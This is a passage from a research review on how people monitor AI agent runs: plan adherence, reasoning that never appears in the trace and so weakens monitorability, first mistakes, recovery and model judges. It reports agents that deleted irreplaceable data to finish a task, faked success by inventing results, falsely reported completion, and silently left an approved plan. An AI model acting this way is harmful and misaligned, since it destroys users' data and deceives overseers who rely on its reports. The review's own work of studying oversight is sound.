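For three of the four models, the score for how closely a run followed the plan barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones. Results were similar for the standard plan without reminders. Successful runs scored significantly higher for DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, but not for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, successful runs scored slightly lower, because this model followed the plan more closely on hard bugs, which it was less likely to fix.

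On SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs are harder and less likely to have appeared in training data, the overall score was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models tended to alternate between reading and patching without reaching validation. This evidence is thin because the models fixed so few of the 266 bugs in Python projects that Liu and colleagues kept only the 31 that at least one model had fixed under the standard plan. The comparison also can't show whether the score dropped because hard bugs make agents stray from any plan, or because the agents had followed the plan on SWE-bench Verified partly from having seen similar runs in training.

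### Plans that the models wrote

SWE-agent's plan is the same for every bug, whereas the list in the spreadsheet product is specific to the job. The study by Oota and colleagues is closer to that situation. They used three models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on four benchmarks:

- ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a text simulation, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine.
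- Mind2Web has 1,341 tasks on websites.
- WebArena, which also tests agents on websites, supplied 204 tasks.
- SWE-bench Verified supplied 500 bugs.

Oota and colleagues tested each model under three conditions: plain ReAct (no stated plan), Plan+ReAct (the plan is advisory) and Planning-as-Routing (the plan is enforced). They repeated the runs with three random seeds.

A program checked the Plan+ReAct runs by discarding any text in the plan that did not describe an action and matching the remaining steps to what the agent did. A run counted as keeping the plan's structure only if every step matched an action in the declared order, though extra actions in between were allowed. The table shows the percentage of runs that kept the structure, from the model with the lowest percentage to the one with the highest.

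| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

These ranges come from the detailed results. The abstract gives 22 to 45% for the first three benchmarks, a range that excludes Gemma-4's 12% on SWE-bench Verified. For WebArena, the paper's discussion gives 66 to 69%, which is higher than the range in its detailed results. Some groups of long plans are very small.

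Part of the decline with length comes from the check itself, because a longer plan offers more chances to miss a step. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of its plans of four or five steps, which implies about an 81% chance of carrying out each step in order. At that rate it would follow 26% of plans with six or seven steps and 15% of plans with eight to ten. The actual figures were 31% and 10%, so length alone may account for most of the decline. On ALFWorld, however, Gemma-4 fell from 50% for plans of four or five steps to 5% for plans of six or seven, whereas a constant rate per step would have given about 36%. Longer plans there may go with harder tasks, and the limit of 24 actions per run leaves less room to finish them.

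People also disagree about what it means to follow a plan. Two annotators judged whether the agent had kept the declared structure in the same 100 ALFWorld runs, and they agreed on 71. Cohen's kappa was only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's judgments matched each annotator's about as well as the annotators' judgments matched each other. So the percentages depend on a strict rule that reasonable readers would not always apply in the same way.

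### What enforcement gained

DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld was 48% with an advisory plan and 92% with the best enforced plan. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 36% and 44%.

| How DeepSeek-V4 worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated plan | 44% | 38% | 46% |
| Advisory plan | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| Enforced, fixed list | 56% | 37% | 37% |
| Enforced, list revised after each step | 63% | 40% | 39% |
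| Enforced, subgoals given to workers | 84% | 44% | 54% |
| Enforced, several candidate plans | 92% | 40% | 58% |
| Enforced, model chooses the type of plan | 72% | 42% | 46% |

The executor for candidate plans reached 92% by trying three or four plans per task, each from a fresh start, and having a judge model choose among the runs. Extra attempts explain only a small part of its advantage. When Oota and colleagues ran plain ReAct three times and used the same judge, the success rate was 53%. A judge that always picked a successful run when there was one would have raised that to only 60%. The executor that hands subgoals to workers reached 84% without trying alternative plans.

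Trying several plans also requires an environment that can be restored between attempts. A simulated kitchen can be reset, but an agent that tried three plans for the spreadsheet job could send the finance director three emails.

A manager who approves eight steps probably expects something like the enforced fixed list, in which the agent carries out the steps as written. For DeepSeek-V4, the enforced list worked moderately better than an advisory plan on ALFWorld, about the same on SWE-bench Verified and ten percentage points worse on WebArena. Other models responded differently. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4 succeeded on 15% of tasks with an advisory plan and 52% with an enforced fixed list. Enforcement can clearly help, but DeepSeek-V4's large gains came from dividing up the work or trying several plans, and enforcing a list does neither.

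The best executor for each benchmark is also known only in hindsight. When DeepSeek-V4 chose the type of plan itself, it reached 72% on ALFWorld instead of 92%. Oota and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models matched plans to tasks better than randomly assigning the same mix of choices would.

An advisory plan barely changed DeepSeek-V4's results, whereas the programming agents that Liu and colleagues studied did better with one. Who wrote the plan may explain the difference. Developers wrote SWE-agent's plan from experience, so it could include phases that a model tended to skip. A plan that a model has just written for itself may add little to what the model would have done anyway.

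It was also hard to predict success by reading the plan. Oota and colleagues had a different model rate the ALFWorld plans of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 from 0 to 3, using only the goal, the available tools and the text of the plan. The correlation between rating and success was at most 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's advisory plans averaged 2.84, yet fewer than half of those runs succeeded. Many average ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The rater was also a model, and experiments with users test whether plausible plans mislead people too.

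### Sensible departures

An agent that departs from its plan may have learned something the plan did not anticipate. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial", and parts of both studies support this. GPT-5 mini mostly skipped reproduction on easier bugs, where the bug report likely contained enough to find the fault. Devstral-small did not follow an instruction to patch before reproducing, an order that developers would usually consider worse.

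The strongest evidence comes from plans that agents did not finish. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 did best when it gave subgoals to workers. In the one seed for which Oota and colleagues report completion, its plans in this setup averaged 13.7 steps, of which it completed two. It finished the whole plan in 0.5% of runs but fixed the bug in 44%, so nearly all the successful runs left the plan unfinished. A progress bar based on the plan would have stopped at about 15% in a typical run, whether or not the agent had fixed the bug.

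Other departures look like failures to keep track of the plan. Reminders improved the results of all four models in the study by Liu and colleagues, which suggests that the agents had not been leaving the plan mainly for good reasons. An ALFWorld run recorded by Oota and colleagues contains both kinds of departure. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can, and its plan listed the fridge and the countertop as places to look. It opened the fridge, didn't find the tomato there, and reasonably moved on to the countertop, where it took the tomato. Nearly all of the next 16 actions were attempts to operate the microwave, including repeatedly opening and closing it. None of the 20 listed actions takes the tomato to the garbage can.

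Neither of the main measures can separate these cases. The table below applies both to six invented runs of the four-phase plan.

| What the agent does | Overall score, Liu and colleagues | Structure kept, Oota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All phases in order, correct patch | 1.00 | Yes |
| All phases in order, wrong patch | 1.00 | Yes |
| All phases in order, plus the project's existing tests | 0.93 | Yes |
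| Reproduction before navigation, the rest in order | 0.91 | No |
| Skips reproduction because the cause is obvious | 0.83 | No |
| Skips reproduction because it has lost track of the plan | 0.83 | No |

Unlike the yes-or-no check, the score from 0 to 1 distinguishes a small departure from a large one. But the score records only broad phases, so an agent could read the wrong files and edit the wrong function without lowering it. The check works on the individual steps of a plan written for one task. Both measures compare the plan with the sequence of actions and leave out what the agent had observed, so they give the last two runs identical results.

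Oota and colleagues also wrote instructions for a model to judge adherence, and these handle explicit changes of plan better. If the agent revises its remaining steps, the judge compares its later actions with the revised version. This separates announced changes from silent ones, although it doesn't establish whether a change was wise. If the agent updates the list before it acts, the manager can object, but if it leaves the old list on the screen and does something else, the manager is supervising a plan the agent is no longer following.

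### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

Users might be able to tell the last two runs in the table apart by reading the agent's written reasoning. If an agent writes "the cause is obvious, so I will skip the test", the user can judge that decision. But this helps only if the text includes the reasoning behind the decision, and recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

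The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the recent results. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

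In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached at most about six minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the models took.

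Further progress in AI may strengthen this ability. In OpenAI's experiments in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models did more reasoning without writing it down if their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, could also increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents more evidence of the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. The OpenAI researchers call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through written reasoning.

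These results show what models can do without writing, but they don't show that agents conceal their intentions in ordinary work. The results may not change much for small decisions. A person can choose the name column at step 3 in a few seconds, and much weaker models could make that choice without mentioning it. So the manager could never have assumed that the agent made no choice between columns just because the trace didn't mention them.

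A person might take half an hour to decide whether to abandon an approved approach halfway through a job. An agent may now be able to make that decision without writing anything down, although mathematics problems are only a rough guide to such decisions. The lack of a stated reason for a departure from the plan therefore does not show that it was an accident, and a stated reason may leave out part of what led to the decision. Showing users the reasoning that some products hide would not reveal reasons the agent never wrote down.

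The agent's actions and their effects are better evidence of what happened because they do not depend on the agent's account of its reasons. In the spreadsheet run, the script at step 3 and the missing customer number would show the bad merge even if the agent had explained nothing. But they would not show whether the agent overlooked the customer numbers or considered them and chose to use names, so the manager would still have to guess whether it would do the same next time.

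## Analyses of agent runs: what happens after the first mistake

In the spreadsheet run, the agent made its first mistake at step 3, took five more steps and reported success. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 recorded runs to see what agents do after a mistake. The agent still completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. The rate was 72% for fixing software but 19% for terminal tasks, where the agent works by typing commands.

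The terminal tasks, from TerminalBench, supplied 1,851 of the runs. Another 565 came from versions of SWE-bench, and 102 from BixBench, whose questions are about biological data. Rahman and colleagues call the TerminalBench runs "computer use", although the agents do not click through applications as a person would. Most of the runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### What counted as a mistake

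Annotators marked a step as wrong if it met three conditions. It had to be a decision that changed something, so reading a file did not count. It had to be wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. It also had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task, although a later step might offset the damage.

Step 3 of the spreadsheet run meets all three conditions. If the file had contained no customer numbers, merging by name might have been reasonable. An annotator would then have marked no mistake, even though the totals were wrong.

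Two annotators read each run independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained the first one. For the software and terminal runs, Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised labels from existing datasets, including one from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). *CodeTracer*'s annotators started from the failing test and worked backward, asking at each point which earlier decision had caused the error. This method uses hindsight, which the newer definition excludes, so some of the labels may mark steps that looked wrong only once the result was known.

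Agreement on where a run went wrong can be much lower when runs are longer. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students used the complete records of failed runs to look for the earliest decisive error. These runs averaged 156 steps, compared with about 30 in the software and terminal runs. Two students labelling the same run chose the same step 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements.

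### How often agents recovered

Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered if it contained a mistake and still solved the task. Their totals imply the following split.

| | Task solved | Task not solved |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake marked | 343 | 783 |
| No mistake marked | 804 | 588 |

The recovery rate of 30.5% comes from the first row and depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Of the runs with a mistake, 829 were terminal runs and only 259 were software runs. With equal numbers of each, the rate would have been about 45%. Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery findings as "directional".

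Scoring recovery by the final outcome also leaves out some of what users would want to know. If an agent returns to a correct approach but then runs out of steps, the score doesn't count that as recovery. An agent that passes the final test is counted as recovered even if it deleted something the user needed along the way.

The 588 failed runs with no marked mistake are 43% of all failures. Rahman and colleagues describe them as failures that build up through several weak decisions. Advice to find and repair the first mistake would not help users with these runs.

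To estimate how often agents noticed their mistakes, Rahman and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning that followed each one. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. Agents that did notice usually did so because the environment had returned an error message. They caught the mistake without such help in only about one run in seven. This method misses agents that noticed a mistake without writing about it, so the true share that never noticed could be lower.

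In 72.6% of the runs with a mistake, the agent carried on without correcting it. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of not recovering, not noticing and carrying on a "failure signature". All three occurred together in 13.7% of the runs, compared with about 19% expected if they were unrelated. The share is lower because agents were most likely to miss their mistakes in software tasks, which they usually solved anyway.

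### Why noticing did not help

| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a mistake that solved the task | 72% | 19% |
| The same, if the agent noticed the mistake | 76% | 18% |
| The same, if it did not notice | 76% | 16% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Failed runs whose last step looks correct | 70.7% | 87.6% |

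The second and third rows must come from a slightly different set of runs, since both software rates are above the overall 72%. Within each kind of work, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery. In the combined data, agents that noticed their mistakes appear to recover less often because most of them were working on terminal tasks, where recovery was rare.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of work to feedback. In 76% of the software runs with a mistake, the agent overlooked it when reasoning. But software projects usually have tests. A failing test shows the agent that something is wrong, even if the agent never works out which decision caused the problem, and a passing test then confirms the repair. In a terminal, an error message may show that a command failed, but there is often no equivalent check on whether the next attempt fixed the problem,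 so an agent can know that something is wrong and still fail to recover.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the tasks differ in more than their feedback. The published shares also imply that roughly three-quarters of the software runs with no marked mistake solved the task, close to the 72% for runs with one. Many of the marked mistakes in software may therefore have done little harm, leaving the agents little to recover from. Mistakes clearly mattered more in terminal runs, since about half of the terminal runs without one succeeded.

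*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which traces 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from the original fault to the visible symptom, also found that noticing a problem is not enough. In one system, Magentic-One, a coordinating agent keeps a record of progress and can flag when the team is stuck in a loop. It detected a problem in 41% of the system's failed runs, but this did not lead to an effective response. In 90% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief, but no agent used it.

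The spreadsheet job is more like a terminal task than a software task, because the agent's only check could not detect the bad merge. Counting the customer numbers before and after the merge would have given the agent the feedback it lacked.

### How soon a run is lost

After an agent makes a mistake, a user has to step in while the run can still succeed. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examines 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. The median decisive mistake came at step 7. The agent typically had one more step before it could no longer succeed, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

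*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measures this window more directly. The researchers had an agent continue many times from different points in each of 47 coding runs and recorded how often it solved the task. The decisive step is the one at which this success rate falls most. The median decisive step was 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. In a quarter of the runs, the gap was 30 steps or more.

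By either estimate, a sign that appears ten steps after the mistake will often come too late for the agent to recover by itself. The user may still be able to help by returning the agent to an earlier state and giving it better information. Takeover tests measure this kind of recovery separately.

Giving the agent more steps does not help much either. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 39% of tasks within 10 steps and 47% within 40, but no more when the limit rose to 150. Agents that had committed to a wrong explanation early often spent the extra steps repeating searches and trying edits based on that explanation.

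### Why wrong steps come in clusters

In terminal runs, agents got a step wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one, about 11 times as often. In software runs, errors were nearly 14 times as frequent after a wrong step. Rahman and colleagues calculated these rates from the step labels, without using a model as a judge.

Such large ratios rule out the assumption, used in simple calculations about long runs, that mistakes are independent. About 11% of all steps in the terminal runs were wrong. If mistakes were independent, about 40% of eight-step stretches would contain none. If the chance of a mistake depends on the previous step in the way the measured rates suggest, about 61% would contain none.

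Rahman and colleagues interpret the ratios as the effect of one wrong step on the next. That surely happens, for example when an agent edits the wrong file and then writes a test for the edit. But differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose that in nine out of ten runs, each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, and that in the tenth, where the task is too hard for the agent, the chance is 60%. Suppose also that no step affects any other. Across all runs, a step would still be wrong 47% of the time after a wrong step and 4.5% of the time after a correct one, a ratio of about ten.

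Li and colleagues selected runs for their benchmark partly because these contained clear chains of errors, and this choice may also have raised the ratios. The ratios are good evidence that mistakes cluster, but they don't show how many later mistakes an early correction would prevent.

### Origins and symptoms

Researchers had earlier sorted agent failures mainly by type. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers seven systems of cooperating agents on more than 200 tasks. Its classification, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, breakdowns between agents, and weak checking of results. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentErrorBench, a dataset of 200 failed runs on household, shopping and general-assistant tasks, with errors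 assigned to memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. Zhu, Liu and colleagues also argued that a single root error can spread through later decisions. Another dataset, *TRAIL*, contains 841 errors in 148 runs, and the best model tested on it reached only 11% accuracy.

Rahman and colleagues applied a larger classification to longer runs. They listed 88 kinds of mistake in ten families, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro assign each of the 6,967 marked mistakes to one kind. The model also labelled each mistake as new or as following from an earlier one.

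Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. Only about a third of the faulty actions were new errors, compared with more than two-thirds of the reasoning errors. The share of new errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

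A failed command is easy to see in a trace because it usually produces an error message, but the false assumption behind it may be several steps earlier, in text that nobody has read. If the user corrects only the command, the agent may act on the same assumption again.

These results are more reliable for broad families of mistakes than for individual kinds. Rahman and colleagues had a second model repeat the classification. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for the family and 0.64 for whether a mistake was new, but only 0.30 for the exact kind. Both models belong to Google's Gemini series, so they may share biases that raise their agreement. For these reasons, Rahman and colleagues draw no conclusions from individual kinds of mistakes.

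Ten of the 88 kinds never occurred, including guessing at an ambiguous instruction when the agent should have asked. This doesn't show that such guessing is rare in ordinary use, because benchmark tasks come with fixed instructions and a fixed test of success, and there is normally no user to answer a question. The manager's request to "clean the data", by contrast, came with neither a definition of a duplicate nor a test. Benchmarks are therefore poor at revealing the misunderstandings that users might hope to catch by reading a plan.

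### Failures that look like successes

Rahman and colleagues found that about 71% of the failed software runs and 88% of the failed terminal runs ended silently, on a step labelled correct.

Much of these figures comes from failed runs in which annotators marked no mistake, since such runs end on a correct step by definition. They make up about half of the failed software runs and 43% of the failed terminal runs. This is hardly reassuring for users, because the annotators of the dataset by Li and colleagues had the reference solution and could rerun the work when in doubt, whereas a manager sees only a list of steps marked as done.

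A run that ends without a visible error may still have shown signs of failure earlier. Of the 47 coding runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, 40 contained an explicit sign of failure at some point after the agent's first edit. In the other seven, the agent usually submitted a patch that did not fix the problem. A product that keeps earlier warnings on the screen, instead of showing only the last message, would therefore help in many cases.

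Some runs that pass their final test do damage on the way. In one example from Rahman and colleagues, the disk filled up while an agent was building a software project. The agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

The deletion could not have appeared in an earlier plan, because the agent issued the command only when the disk filled up. The record of the run would show the command, but the user would have to recognise the directory and know that no other copy existed to spot the mistake.

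An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases. Annotators had labelled 54% of these actions as correct steps, because a step counted as a mistake only if it led away from solving the task. Deleting somebody's experiment to free up space can bring the agent closer to finishing, so it can count as correct under this definition.

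Only 3 to 14 of the solved runs (roughly 0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked success, for example by inventing a result they should have calculated. This was most common in open-ended scientific tasks, which had no automatic check to expose it.

### Models as readers of the record

If people can't read every step, another model might read the record and point to the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues built TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps, to test this. Each model received the task and the complete run, and had to give the number of the first wrong step or say there was none. The table shows how often each model named the correct step in runs that contained a mistake.

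| Model | Software | Terminal | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The science runs were much shorter, with a median of fewer than ten steps in those that contained a mistake, which probably explains much of the difference. The models often came close to the first mistake without finding the exact step, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in 49% of the software runs. This is useful to a person who is going to read that part of the record anyway, but a program that automatically rolls back to the step before the mistake would keep the mistake if the model placed it three steps too late.

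Rahman and colleagues describe it as far easier to tell whether a run contains a mistake at all. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged runs that really had a mistake with the share of faulty runs that the model flagged. The best scores were 69.9% for software and 88.2% for terminal tasks. So many runs in the benchmark contain mistakes that a program flagging every run would score about 68% and 86%, only slightly below the best models.

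The models also made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty software runs, but about two in five of its warnings were false, so users would soon learn to ignore them. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%, and its users would wrongly take the absence of a warning as a good sign.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on their longer runs. Reading a whole run at once, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step in 17% of cases and Kimi K3 in 11%. A more structured method raised these figures to 30% and 31.5%. It summarises the run in segments, picks out suspicious steps, retrieves their original text and checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. Pairs of human annotators reached 40% agreement, which makes these rates look less poor, although experts had reviewed the final labels.

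One of their examples shows why the search is difficult. An agent planning a trip recorded the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate arithmetic error in the food and activity budget but left the room price wrong. The correction could easily have made the budget look more trustworthy, much as "Totals match" did at step 6 of the spreadsheet run.

### What Scout adds

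Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, to label each step of a run as correct or incorrect. Scout has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so it costs less to run than the leading models. They first trained it on analyses that Gemini 3 Flash wrote with access to the human annotators' labels. They then had Scout write its own analyses and rewarded it when its labels matched the annotators' labels.

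The design of this reward deals with a problem that any monitor of long runs faces, which is that most steps are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the reward were the average of the two, Scout could score 0.5 by approving every step. Rahman and colleagues therefore used the product for runs that contained a mistake:

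R_step = R_c × R_i

The step score is now the share of wrong steps Scout catches multiplied by the share of correct steps it approves, so approving everything or rejecting everything scores zero. If Scout catches three of four wrong steps and approves 12 of 16 correct ones, it scores 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. This score makes up 70% of the reward, and the rest depends on whether Scout's verdict on the whole run is correct.

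Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger models on runs kept out of its training. It was also more accurate on the science runs, although it had trained only on software and terminal tasks. This suggests that locating the first mistake depends more on suitable training than on model size.

Rahman and colleagues then used Scout to choose among several finished runs of the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% using Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose. That benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout raised the rate from 75.6% to 78.0%, compared with 77.4% using Gemini 3 Flash.

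Flaws in Scout's training labels make it less reliable as a warning system. The published counts imply that about 570 of the 1,328 software and terminal runs labelled as entirely correct had failed their task. Scout trained on a subset of this data, so it probably learned to label many runs as correct when the failure had built up gradually.

Choosing among finished runs also doesn't repair any of them and, like trying several plans, suits only tasks that an agent can repeat without lasting effects. In the spreadsheet run, a warning at step 3 would have been more useful. Rahman and colleagues propose using a model like Scout to make an agent stop and reconsider during a run, but they tested Scout only on completed runs. Scout can use later steps in a completed run as evidence about earlier ones, whereas a monitor at step 3 would have to judge the merge from the customer list, the script and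 the message "10 duplicates removed".

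## Benchmarks of recovery: repairing, rolling back, restarting and changing the task mid-run

Even with a warning at step 3, someone would have had to put customer 2210 back in the spreadsheet, either by repairing the file or by returning to an earlier state. Researchers test recovery by giving an agent a run that has already gone wrong, or by changing the task partway through.

### Taking over a damaged run

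*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated desktop with 17 applications for email, banking, shopping and similar tasks. The researchers built long tasks by joining shorter ones so that a result from one, such as a date or a price, became an input to the next. A program had worked out the correct value at every step, so the researchers could trace each failure to its source.

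Six agents attempted the tasks, and 619 of their failed runs became the test cases. In each run, Hu and colleagues identified the root cause, which is the earliest harmful action that the agent never undid. It resembles a first mistake, but the agent may not have had the evidence to avoid it. Experts corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each case contained just one mistake. The harness then replayed the run to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause and returned control to the agent that had made the mistake. This produced 2,250 starting points.

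The agent received the task and its own history, including the latest 20 screenshots, but no warning that anything was wrong. It could take up to 100 more steps, and a case counted as completed if any of three tries succeeded. To measure awareness, a language model checked whether the agent's first three passages of reasoning mentioned a problem in the earlier work. The ranges below cover the six takeover points, and the last column gives results on the shorter original tasks.

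| Agent | Starting points | Mistakes noticed | Damaged runs completed | Completed from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 571 | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% | 5.1% |

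Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest awareness, detecting 44.0% of its mistakes at five steps after the root cause, but it completed none of the tasks from there. GPT 5.5 had the highest completion rate, 25.5%, at 20 steps, where it detected only 16.2% of its mistakes. GPT 5.5 had about a dozen cases per takeover point, so the differences between its results at those points may be due to chance.

Noticing a mistake made little difference here too. On average across the six agents, a program that checked the final state passed 15.6% of the runs in which the agent noticed the mistake and 12.2% of the others. This check was apparently more lenient than the one used for the table, since one agent passed it in over 30% of single runs. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. Some agents counted as not noticing the mistake probably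 fixed the damage without mentioning it early on.

The median delay before a mistake became explicit was 17 steps, and 60% of the mistakes that became explicit did so only at the last step. In one run, the user asked Kimi-K3 for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on without it, and at step 43 falsely reported that it had finished.

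Reading the plan beforehand would have exposed few of these mistakes. Annotators classified 21% of the root causes as planning errors, and some of those were facts the agent invented while it worked. Another 36% were mainly misreadings of the screen or of the agent's own progress, which happen only while the agent is working.

Kimi-K3 did well from a clean start but noticed fewer of its own mistakes than OpenCUA-72B, which could complete hardly any tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that clean-start success does not reliably predict whether an agent will notice its mistakes. The comparison is imprecise because each agent faced its own failures, and a strong agent's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Better evidence comes from placing a weaker model, which the researchers had trained to recover, in Kimi-K3's damaged runs. Right after the root cause, this model noticed 25.0% of the mistakes,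 compared with 13.9% for Kimi-K3, and completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6%. At 15 steps after the root cause, it no longer completed more tasks than Kimi-K3.

### Training on recoveries

The weaker model was Qwen3.5-35B, trained on 8,577 recoveries. To produce these, Hu and colleagues gave the original model a damaged run and a hint that identified the faulty step. After eight failed attempts, a second hint added evidence that the step was wrong, and after eight more, a third named the affected data. If all 24 attempts failed, a teacher model got one try. They kept the first attempt that completed the task and removed the hint, so that the model would learn to find mistakes nobody had pointed out.

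They also trained a copy of the model on the same amount of text from successful runs, to separate the effect of training on recovery from the effect of training in general.

| Training | Mistakes noticed | Damaged runs completed | Completed from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Training on recoveries improved the model much more than training on successful runs did, even on tasks that started without a mistake. But the trained model still failed to complete about 98% of these damaged runs, which came from the original model's failures. The project's cost records also list 3,350 attempts by the teacher model, which suggests that the original model had failed 24 times in each of those cases, even with a hint naming the affected data. At least with a weak model, a user may need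 to do more than point out the exact mistake.

Training can also help models recover from mistakes that produce an error message. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, found that small models often repeat an invalid tool call after such a message. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own failed calls, each followed by a description of the fault, and its recovery rate rose by 5.7 percentage points.

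### Changing the request mid-run

Users also redirect runs in which the agent has done nothing wrong. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. A model rewrote each task's request so that the user had to fix it in a later message. That message added a missing detail (an addition), corrected a wrong one (a revision) or dropped an unnecessary constraint (a retraction).

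The agent first worked on the flawed request to the end. Zou and colleagues then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. For comparison, they scored the original run, which never received the message, against the final request. The following success rates come from the published counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
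| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |
| All six without the message | 8–13% | 1–5% | 13–30% |

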